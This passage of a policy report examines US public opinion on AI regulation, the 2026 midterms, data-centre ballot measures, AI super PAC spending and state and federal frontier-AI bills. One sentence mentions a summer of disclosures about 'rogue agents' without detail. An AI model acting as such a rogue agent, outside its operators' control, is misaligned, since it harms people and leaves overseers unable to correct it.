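In the conjoint experiment, people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to harm them personally preferred safety more strongly, while their left-right political position made little difference. This suggests that a campaign would do better to describe the danger than to appeal to party loyalty. In research that Cremaschi and colleagues review, support for regulation also tends to rise when people learn of specific risks, such as surveillance or discrimination by automated systems. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not change anyone's perception of risk. Naturally cautious people might both see more danger and prefer safety, in which case describing the danger would have less effect than the comparison implies.

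Opinion on AI could still become partisan. Trump gave his supporters a clear cue when he opposed a slowdown. Between 29 May and 1 June 2026, 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In the Associated Press-NORC poll in late September, 54% said it was developing too fast. The lower figure could mean that Trump persuaded some of his supporters, but it could also reflect ordinary differences between two pollsters. A proper test would show some Republicans, chosen at random, the president's position before asking them the question.

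Republicans already trust the United States to regulate AI effectively more than Democrats do. In Pew's survey of about 3,600 Americans in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had some or a lot of trust in it to do so, according to Mahoning Matters. This gap may mostly reflect how each party views the Republican president. The parties were closer when Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, and 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said she would have done about the same, according to the Miami Herald (2026). The political scientist Matt Levendusky said in a statement that shared concern "offers real potential rewards to either party".

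Levendusky's point also implies a risk for supporters of regulation. If one party wins those rewards by making AI its own issue, voters on the other side may start to oppose rules they now favour. Members of Congress would then find it harder to sponsor bills with the other party, and any law that needs sixty votes in the Senate depends on bipartisan sponsors.

### What people say after a briefing

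When the Program for Public Consultation (2025) surveyed Americans in August 2025, about three in ten, and nearly half of independents, had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. The programme, based at the University of Maryland, therefore briefs people before asking their opinion. Its questionnaire described the trillions of dollars that experts expect AI to add to the world economy, then the concerns of people in the industry, government and the workforce. The answers show what people might think if they knew more. This makes them useful to a legislator writing a law, but less useful for predicting an election, because most voters get no briefing.

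Unlike polls, deliberative forums let people question experts and argue with one another. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online forum on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants were willing to let chatbots remember past conversations or behave like humans, as long as users knew about it. A poll that offered only a ban or no rule would have missed that condition. However, Meta chose the subject, and participants discussed how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should be allowed to build them.

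In a small British experiment during the week of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 people from different backgrounds, who attended public events about AI and then wrote recommendations. They called for a global body to govern AI and a British system that gave citizens a central role. The group was too small to represent the country and had no power over the summit. But its recommendations show that people without technical training can propose institutions and remedies within a week, which sceptics of public involvement often doubt.

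Forums like these could help people agree on a solution, which is where public demand is weakest. Most people already want AI under human control but disagree about who should ensure it. A forum of several hundred randomly chosen citizens could weigh whether that should be Congress, the states or an international body, and report what its members would accept as a second choice. Legislators could still ignore the result, so a forum is more likely to matter when a parliament has promised in advance to respond to its findings.

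### What legislators and officials think

Officials may hold back because they disagree with the public, or because they don't feel able to judge the issue. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the second explanation. The researchers surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI widely known. A majority favoured government oversight of AI, and Republicans moved towards majority support between the two surveys. Many officials also felt poorly informed and unprepared to make decisions about it. The data are too old to describe opinion in 2026, and local officials do not regulate frontier models, but officials who support oversight and feel unprepared could easily delay acting.

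In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. Some legislators received a story and others received expert information, and the researchers recorded whether they followed up, such as by clicking a link. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information. This is good evidence of what gets legislators' attention, since they were doing their ordinary work and did not know they were in an experiment. However, following a link takes seconds and does not commit a legislator to sponsoring or voting for a bill.

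Technical experts' views are a poor substitute for those of officials or voters. Stanford HAI reports that in Pew's 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, 73% of the experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. An official who takes advice mainly from people in the field will hear a much more hopeful account than her voters would give her. The experts may turn out to be right about jobs, but they are not the people who would lose them, and it is voters who decide whether she stays in office.

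### What stated preferences cannot show

Asking people directly how an issue would affect their vote tends to exaggerate its influence. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) describes a poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against preemption of state AI laws. Asked about a Democrat in Congress who voted to block those laws, 61% of Democratic voters and 68% of independents said the vote would make them less inclined to back that member. Few of those Democrats would vote for a Republican over it, particularly when the Republican is likely to favour preemption too. The threat is more realistic in a primary, where they could choose another Democrat. Votes and exit polls are better evidence, because by then voters have had to weigh AI against everything else.

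Pollsters also rarely mention what people would lose if AI development slowed. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of respondents thought AI would have a positive effect on medical research, and only 16% expected a negative one. Someone who wants slower development might change her mind if it delayed a treatment her father needed. Another might think it over and still want a slowdown because she considers the danger greater. Pollsters can't tell these two people apart if they ask only about pace.

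Conjoint experiments could measure how much people would pay for a safety requirement. Researchers could describe two safety laws, randomly vary whether each would add $2, $10 or $30 a month to the price of AI services, and measure how much support falls as the price rises. If a safety requirement raised the chance that people chose a law by 12 points and each extra $10 lowered it by 4 points, the requirement would be worth about $30 a month to respondents. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals had no price, so their 12-point result cannot be converted into dollars.

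Even those dollar amounts would be hypothetical. Actions are more reliable evidence of demand, such as cancelling a subscription after a safety failure, giving money to a campaign or phoning a representative. Most of the 64% who said AI was developing too fast will do none of these things. The few people who do may influence Congress more than all the rest, whichever side they are on.

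## AI in the 2026 United States elections

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters had to weigh AI against other issues, which most polls on AI had not asked them to do. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and supporters of regulation soon attributed the victory partly to public anger about AI. That anger probably helped Democrats in some races, but most of the evidence concerns the data centres that train and run AI models, and voters gave more weight to prices, corruption and the president.

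### What voters told pollsters

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 56% of voters in an NBC News exit poll said data centres were important to their vote for Congress, with 23% calling them "crucial" and 33% a "major" factor. Voters could name as many factors as they liked. About nine in ten said government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the cost of living was, according to CBS News (2026). When voters had to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

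The answer "crucial" separates the issues better because fewer people choose it. In the AP Voter Poll, more than half of voters called corruption crucial and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Both shares are about twice the 23% who called data centres crucial.

Several news organizations published similar figures on data centres, but these probably come from one survey and so do not confirm one another. SSRS's *State level findings 2025 voter polls* explains that the polling company runs one Voter Poll for the national news organizations, combining interviews at polling places with mail, phone, text and panel surveys. The 56% that NBC and CNBC both reported and the "over half" in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) are therefore probably the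 same result. The AP Voter Poll appears to come from the same survey.

The question also combined AI and data centres. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes the 56% as voters for whom "AI and data centers" mattered, while other reports mention only data centres. A voter who feared a higher electricity bill and a voter who feared that people would lose control of AI could both have answered "crucial". Pollsters could have told them apart by asking half the sample about AI and the other half about data centres. In a separate exit poll question about AI alone, two-thirds of voters said it would do society more harm than good, but that question did not measure whether AI had affected their vote.

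Calling an issue crucial also doesn't mean that it changed anyone's vote. About two-thirds of the 56% were Democrats (Trish, 2026, *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*), and many of them would have voted for a Democrat anyway. If one in 20 of the voters who answered "crucial" switched from a Republican to a Democrat because of data centres, that would be 1.15% of all voters and would move the margin between the parties by 2.3 points. That could decide a close race, but the exit poll cannot show whether the true share was one in 20, one in five or nearly zero.

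### The local ballot measures

People in ten states also voted directly on data centres. Of the 41 local measures on the ballot that day, 40 resulted in new limits or requirements, according to the final count in The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections, reported the same total, and Talking Points Memo's *Americans Brought Their Righteous Anger Toward Big Tech Oligarchs and Data Centers* used Ballotpedia's results.

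Other totals circulated, mostly because people counted at different times or over different periods. Engadget's figure of 33 out of 45 was a partial count from another tracker early on Wednesday morning, when 33 restrictive measures had passed, six more were on course to pass, one had failed and five places had posted no results. NPR's *From data centers to abortion* (Javaid, 2026) gives a total of "more than 40" measures, which is consistent with either tracker.

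By 4 November, Ballotpedia had found at least 50 measures on data centres across the whole year. Voters had decided 47 of them and favoured limits in 46, according to Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*. The total includes votes held before November. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose by 66% to 34% to require voter approval for large tax-incentive districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In June, early results pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban in Monterey Park, California, according to Baustin (2026), in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*. A consultancy counted 44 restrictive measures approved in November, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The counts may differ because trackers disagree about which measures concern data centres.

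All the trackers list the same single exception, Harwood, North Dakota. Voters in the town of about 800 people rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects. A data centre was already under way there, and local leaders argued that restrictions would cost the town revenue.

Many of the 40 successful measures were not bans. The most common kind in the Midwest capped a data centre's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Oxford County, Maine, voted 76% to 24% for a 180-day pause. Voters in Morgan, Illinois, only advised county officials to impose restrictions. Other measures were much stricter. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) counts outright bans in 11 Ohio municipalities. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that a Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data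 centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

The margins were large in both conservative and liberal places. Bans won 77% of the vote in Edgewater, Florida, and 82% in Alhambra, California. But *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, counted only 265,967 people who voted on the measures, 77% of whom favoured restrictions. More than 100 million Americans usually vote in a midterm, so this was roughly a quarter of one percent of the electorate. These voters also lived in places where someone had already organized against data centres. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Voters in places without a measure may have been less hostile, though 76% of voters in the NBC exit poll opposed a new data centre in their own community.

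Statewide campaigns were harder to organize than local ones. Campaigners in Ohio wanted a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, but in June they postponed the effort until 2027, according to Ballotpedia (2026). All 21 of Ohio's measures in November were local.

### Electricity, water and human control

Most people who explain their opposition to data centres do not mention control of AI. In an August 2026 survey reported in The Conversation (2026), researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres and let them give reasons in their own words. Of the respondents, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% mentioned quality-of-life concerns such as noise, and 10% mentioned utility costs. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the AI industry. This group includes more than those worried about human control, because people can also distrust the industry over jobs, privacy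 or the wealth of its owners.

The two kinds of concern still overlap. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby, according to CBS News. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future. Some of the 28% who mentioned the environment may also have feared losing their jobs to AI and given the more concrete reason first.

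Whatever their motives, these voters gained control over what companies build in their towns, but not over what a company does with a model in a data centre elsewhere. A 25-megawatt cap does not require anyone to test a model, report an incident or maintain a way to shut the model down. Developers can also move, and analysts in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expected some projects to go to other states.

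If enough places refuse data centers, AI companies could run short of computing power, and development would slow. This is possible, since developers had cancelled more than $260 billion in planned projects in 2026 even before the election, according to a count cited in Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026). But a shortage would slow safety research as well as training, and it would not give officials the power to stop a dangerous model that already exists.

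### Evidence that data centres changed votes

Comparing the voting plans of data centre opponents and supporters would exaggerate the issue's effect, because Democrats are more likely to be opponents. In the August survey, 48% of opponents planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. But 76% of Democrats opposed local data centres, compared with 52% of Republicans. If a sample with these rates of opposition had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and all of them voted for their own party, opponents would favour Democrats by 59% to 41% even if data centres changed nobody's vote.

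The researchers therefore adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. Opponents were still more likely to plan to vote for Democrats for the House and Senate. This is better evidence than the exit poll, but the article does not give the size of the remaining difference, and people answered more than two months before the election. Causation could also run the other way. A Republican who had turned against Trump over prices might have started to dislike data centres because Trump promoted them.

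The Economist matched almost 150,000 respondents in weekly YouGov surveys with their nearest data centre, in an analysis that appears in Hindustan Times' *Data centres are turning Trump voters into Democrats*. It used a demographic model to allow for differences in who lives near data centres. Until May, voting intentions differed little between people who lived near one and people who didn't. After that, the share planning to vote Democratic rose from 54% to 61% among people within 2 kilometres of a data centre, and from 53% to 55% nationally. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 17% of those living nearby now preferred a Democrat, compared with 6% elsewhere.

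The timing makes this more convincing, because a fixed difference between the two groups of residents would have shown up before May. Something else, such as electricity prices, may still have changed in those places over the summer. The effect also reaches few people. Nearby voters moved towards Democrats by about 5 points more than the country did, which could widen the margin among them by up to 10 points. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by 4.9 points after calling him "the face of data centers". About half of Ohio's voters would have had to live within 2 kilometres of a data centre for an effect of that size to account for Brown's whole margin. But Brown's advertisements may have moved voters who lived much further away.

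Republican strategists thought data centres had hurt Husted. A memo from the party's Senate campaign committee, which Truthout quotes, called them "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The committee's view deserves some weight because it had good reason to find out what was hurting its candidate, though a party may prefer to blame data centres rather than its own president.

Ohio's race for governor offers a rough comparison, because both candidates, the Democrat Amy Acton and the Republican Vivek Ramaswamy, proposed some form of moratorium on data centres, according to Helhoski's *Data Centers Are a Potent, Bipartisan Battleground in the Midterms*. Ramaswamy still lost. Perhaps voters did not believe him, or perhaps any Republican would have lost in Ohio that year, whatever he said about data centres. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott also lost, although he had stopped issuing permits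 for data centres after years of welcoming them.

Few Republicans nationally seem to have voted for Democrats. An estimated 6% of Republican voters did so, compared with 5% in 2024, according to The National Memo's *Beyond Midterm's 'Blue Wave,' Voter Perceptions Of Both Parties Are Changing* (2026). More of those who had voted Republican in 2024 did not vote. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates.

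### The two funding networks

AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future supported light federal regulation, while Public First supported stricter rules. The spending figures and results below come from NDTV Profit (2026). The fundraising figures come from election filings and other records reported by Scripps News (2026) before the election.

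| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei; other advocates of AI safety |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

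Together the two networks spent about $117 million, which was large for single-issue groups but small for the election. Elon Musk alone spent roughly four times as much. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million, including $64 million against Brown in Ohio, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

The clearest failure for the industry's side was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a group closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in the Senate race, which she lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, so her victory is weak evidence of voters' views on frontier AI.

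Campaign spending did not reliably win candidates' agreement on AI policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida after supporting state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. The spending may still give the group access to both men, which is more useful to a group that only needs to block laws than to one trying to pass them.

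### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a state legislator and the architect of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June. He was the first major target of Leading the Future, whose affiliate Think Big spent over $8 million opposing him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

The side with almost twice as much money lost, so it is hard to argue that spending decided the result. It is also hard to argue that voters rejected regulation, because Democrats in Manhattan could prefer another candidate for reasons unrelated to AI. Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about deterring legislators elsewhere. Those who wrote a law like the RAISE Act could now expect an expensive campaign against them, but also $15 million in help.

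The victory had drawbacks for Leading the Future. It mobilized advocates of AI safety, and many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for the group. He had already given $25 million that year and backed out of giving another $25 million. In October, the investor Ron Conway, the only Democrat among its named donors, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again.

Two other authors of state AI laws won with Public First's help. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, made his work on AI central to his campaign and won a district that a Republican had carried in 2024. Rutinel's result is better evidence that a candidate can win a competitive seat while campaigning on AI regulation, but he ran in a very good year for Democrats.

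### Why win rates do not measure influence

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. Neither figure shows how many outcomes the money changed, because the groups backed candidates with different chances of winning. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

Suppose a group backs 48 candidates. Of these, 42 are in safe seats, where they would win 95% of the time, and six are in even contests.

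- Safe seats: 42 × 0.95 = 39.9 expected wins.
- Even contests: 6 × 0.5 = 3 expected wins.
- Total: 42.9, or about 43 wins, if the group spends nothing.

A group with this slate could spend $54 million, win 41 races and do slightly worse than it would have expected without spending anything. The shortfall would not prove that the spending hurt its candidates, since luck alone would often move the total by two wins in either direction. Similarly, a group that backed three candidates in safe seats and 14 in even contests would expect about ten wins out of 17 without spending. The real odds for both slates are unknown, so these examples show only that the published totals are compatible with the spending having no influence.

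They are also compatible with the networks having had a great deal of influence. Both networks spent heavily in primaries, then mostly stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections. A group that helps a friendly candidate win the primary in a safe seat has in effect chosen the member of Congress, but this is hard to see from the easy win in November. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare the backed candidates with similar candidates the group did not back, or persuade a group to choose at random where it runs its advertisements.

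Advocates of data-centre moratoriums made a similar mistake in the other direction. Slade and colleagues list at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from the other party. Without knowing how many supporters lost, nobody can tell whether supporting a moratorium helped candidates win.

### The dispute over a mandate

Supporters of regulation claimed a mandate within hours. Representative Greg Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, said they were a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

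Yao's claim is hard to reconcile with what voters said. *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters told the AP Voter Poll they had voted to express opposition to Trump. Two-thirds said his policies had made the economy worse, and about 8 in 10 of them voted for a Democrat for the House, so people who did both made up about 53% of all voters. CBS News (2026) reports that most voters also thought that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran was the wrong decision.

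These answers have the same weakness as the answers about data centres, because a loyal Democrat who blames Trump for the economy would have voted against his party anyway. But the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and Trump's approval stood at 38% in early exit polls, lower than George W. Bush's in 2006, when Republicans lost both chambers. Republicans could have expected a heavy defeat even if nobody had mentioned AI. Data centres more plausibly affected the size of the defeat and which close races Republicans lost.

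The Washington Post, quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, also argued that voters were "demanding better terms" for data centres rather than rejecting them. That describes the caps and temporary pauses well, but not the outright bans in Ohio.

Politicians may act as if they have a mandate to regulate AI, whether or not voters gave them one. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expected members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they feared the industry's money. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said the promise to beat China "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it to. If enough legislators believe that Husted lost his seat because of AI, they will be more willing to regulate. But a senator who fears losing for the same reason has most reason to protect her voters from higher electricity bills, which she can do without regulating how companies train,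 test or shut down their models.

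## How public pressure has affected law in the United States

Legislators had already spent nearly three years writing AI bills under pressure from campaigners, companies and the White House before the November 2026 midterms, which they may treat as a mandate to regulate AI. Comparing successive drafts of those bills can show which of them got what they asked for.

A law that passes after a campaign is weak evidence that the campaign worked, because campaigners can support bills that would have passed anyway, just as super PACs can back candidates in safe seats. A change in a bill's text is stronger evidence if it follows the pressure, matches what a group asked for and has no better explanation. Comparing drafts still misses some influence, because a legislator may drop an idea under pressure before writing it down.

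### California's vetoed bill and its successor

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required developers to write protocols for preventing catastrophes and to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action led the campaign for it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the California Chamber of Commerce and eight of the state's Democrats in Congress opposed it.

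Wiener made concessions in August, before the final vote. He replaced a planned state agency with a smaller board, dropped criminal penalties for false statements and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Assembly passed the bill by 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

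In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also pointed out that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have put California's position as a hub of innovation at "tremendous risk". The similarity between their arguments doesn't prove that the chamber persuaded him, because any governor would worry about losing an industry that pays so much tax.

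The Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Newsom had promised to keep working on a law, and he asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based SB 53 on these ideas. He left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its yearly outside audits and its duties for companies that rent out computing power. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The first objection to SB 1047 now looks less important, because SB 53 also covers only the largest models.

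Changes to the text explain better than public pressure why California's AI safety bill failed in 2024 and a second one passed in 2025. The changes mostly removed what the industry had opposed, and there is little sign that Californians cared much more about AI safety in 2025 than in 2024. The campaign's main achievement may have been to make it uncomfortable for Newsom to do nothing, since he had publicly promised a law when he rejected the first bill.

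### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

SB 53 would have had little effect if Congress had approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. House Republicans put the moratorium into a tax and spending bill in May 2025. It would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill by one vote, and at least one Republican who voted for it, Marjorie Taylor Greene, later said she hadn't known the clause was there.

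OpenAI, Meta, Google, IBM and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were urging Washington to restrain state AI laws, according to a Politico report cited in an essay by the psychologist Gary Marcus and state legislators. More than 100 organizations, 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed the proposed moratorium on such laws. At the end of June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee reached a deal with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for areas such as child safety. Critics said the exceptions were too weak, and she abandoned the deal within about a day. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

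Support for state regulation was much weaker than that margin suggests. Cruz, who wanted a moratorium, voted to remove it because senators had nothing to gain by defending it once it was certain to fail. Removing it took only a simple majority, so the 47 Democrats and independents needed just four Republican votes. Blackburn also had a local reason to object, since Tennessee had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and the music industry wanted to keep it.

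Still, this is the clearest case in which pressure changed the outcome. A clause that had passed one chamber was dropped from the bill, and a senator who had agreed to a compromise publicly reversed her position after specific criticism. The opponents had the easier task of defending existing laws, and they included governors, who were harder for Republican senators to ignore than a poll.

### Preemption by executive order

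Supporters of preemption next tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

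The order asked for a national framework that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI. Child safety had been one of the main concerns of the moratorium's critics, so that exemption may be a concession to them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid or make it expensive for the state to keep. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to federal preemption. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

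### Bills that changed after legislators approved them

Companies can keep lobbying after a legislature has voted, when most voters have stopped paying attention. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December only after the sponsors accepted amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. The industry had lobbied for a weaker bill, while parents and safety groups had asked Hochul to sign the original.

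The amendments brought the bill close to California's SB 53, which the largest developers would have to obey from 1 January 2026. The governor signed about a week after Trump's order, but the similarity to SB 53 suggests that she may not have weakened the bill out of fear of the order. If she wanted to regulate AI without driving companies away, she could have chosen the same model without any threat from Washington. The final law still goes further than SB 53 in some ways. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and the amendments added a new state office to oversee developers.

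In August 2025, Colorado's legislature delayed the start of its 2024 AI act from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026 and left the duties unchanged. The act covers AI used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Technology companies and other employers wanted changes, as did Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the act with reservations. Consumer and labour groups wanted to keep it. The delay came after talks broke down over how to divide liability between the companies that make AI systems and those that use them. Legislators were meeting in a short special session called mainly to deal with a budget shortfall, so lack of time may explain the delay as well as industry pressure does.

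### State laws in 2026

The White House intervened directly against an AI bill in Utah. HB 286, proposed by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter is a good explanation for the bill's failure because it went to the person best placed to stop the bill, which had met little resistance before. But Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, and many bills die there without White House opposition.

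Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. His victory shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and win, though his voters may have had other reasons to prefer him. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the next session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the same legislature passes it over the same objection, that will be better evidence of changed political will than the primary was.

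In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed a broad AI bill, SB 5, at a hearing in March and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois legislators followed California and New York with their own frontier safety law, SB 315. The spread from state to state could reflect public pressure, but copying an existing law is also much easier than writing the first one.

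Newsom had moved somewhat toward regulation by September 2026, when he ordered officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. The order followed a summer of disclosures about rogue agents. The Associated Press reported that possible 2028 presidential candidates, including Newsom, were hurrying to publish AI proposals at the time. He was near the end of his last term as governor, so he faced no more state elections. The disclosures and a possible presidential run could each explain the order, and both involve public pressure, but the second explanation depends on what voters across the country will want in 2028.

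### The administration's case

The administration believes that the United States is in a race with China that it must win, and that AI will drive economic growth. One state's laws can slow down companies that serve the whole country, even though people in other states had no vote on them. In March 2026 the White House therefore asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warns that inconsistent rules could hurt small companies most. He gives the example of laws that require age checks while restricting the personal information needed for them.

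The Trump administration does want to address some of the dangers. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to strengthen their cybersecurity and set up voluntary reviews, in which a developer can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Compulsory reviews could delay every release in an industry where a lead may last only a few months, and agencies might lack the staff to finish them on time.

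The argument about inconsistent rules is reasonable for laws on chatbots or hiring, which affect thousands of businesses. It is weaker for frontier safety laws, because those in California and New York cover only a few very large developers and impose similar requirements. The CCIA also estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI use, and the estimate does not come from an independent body.

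The argument about China depends on how much a rule slows companies down. Marcus and his co-authors reply that compliance costs are trivial for companies worth trillions of dollars and that China regulates AI more than the United States does. Their reply is persuasive about paperwork but less so about a long pause. The administration's argument is also hard to reconcile with its chip policy. It agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in the same month that Trump signed his order against state laws. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Supporters of such sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Even so, if the administration can accept the risk that these sales help China compete, it could probably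 accept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

### How the FRONTIER Act changed

The main federal bill on frontier models has gone through three versions, and critics of preemption have gained something each time. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the first on 4 June 2026 as part of a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state law by barring states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism over preemption, according to Roll Call (2026).

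Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO union federation criticized the preemption clause. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

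The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced it on 23 July, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Some accounts, including Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), date the bill to June, probably through confusion with the discussion draft.

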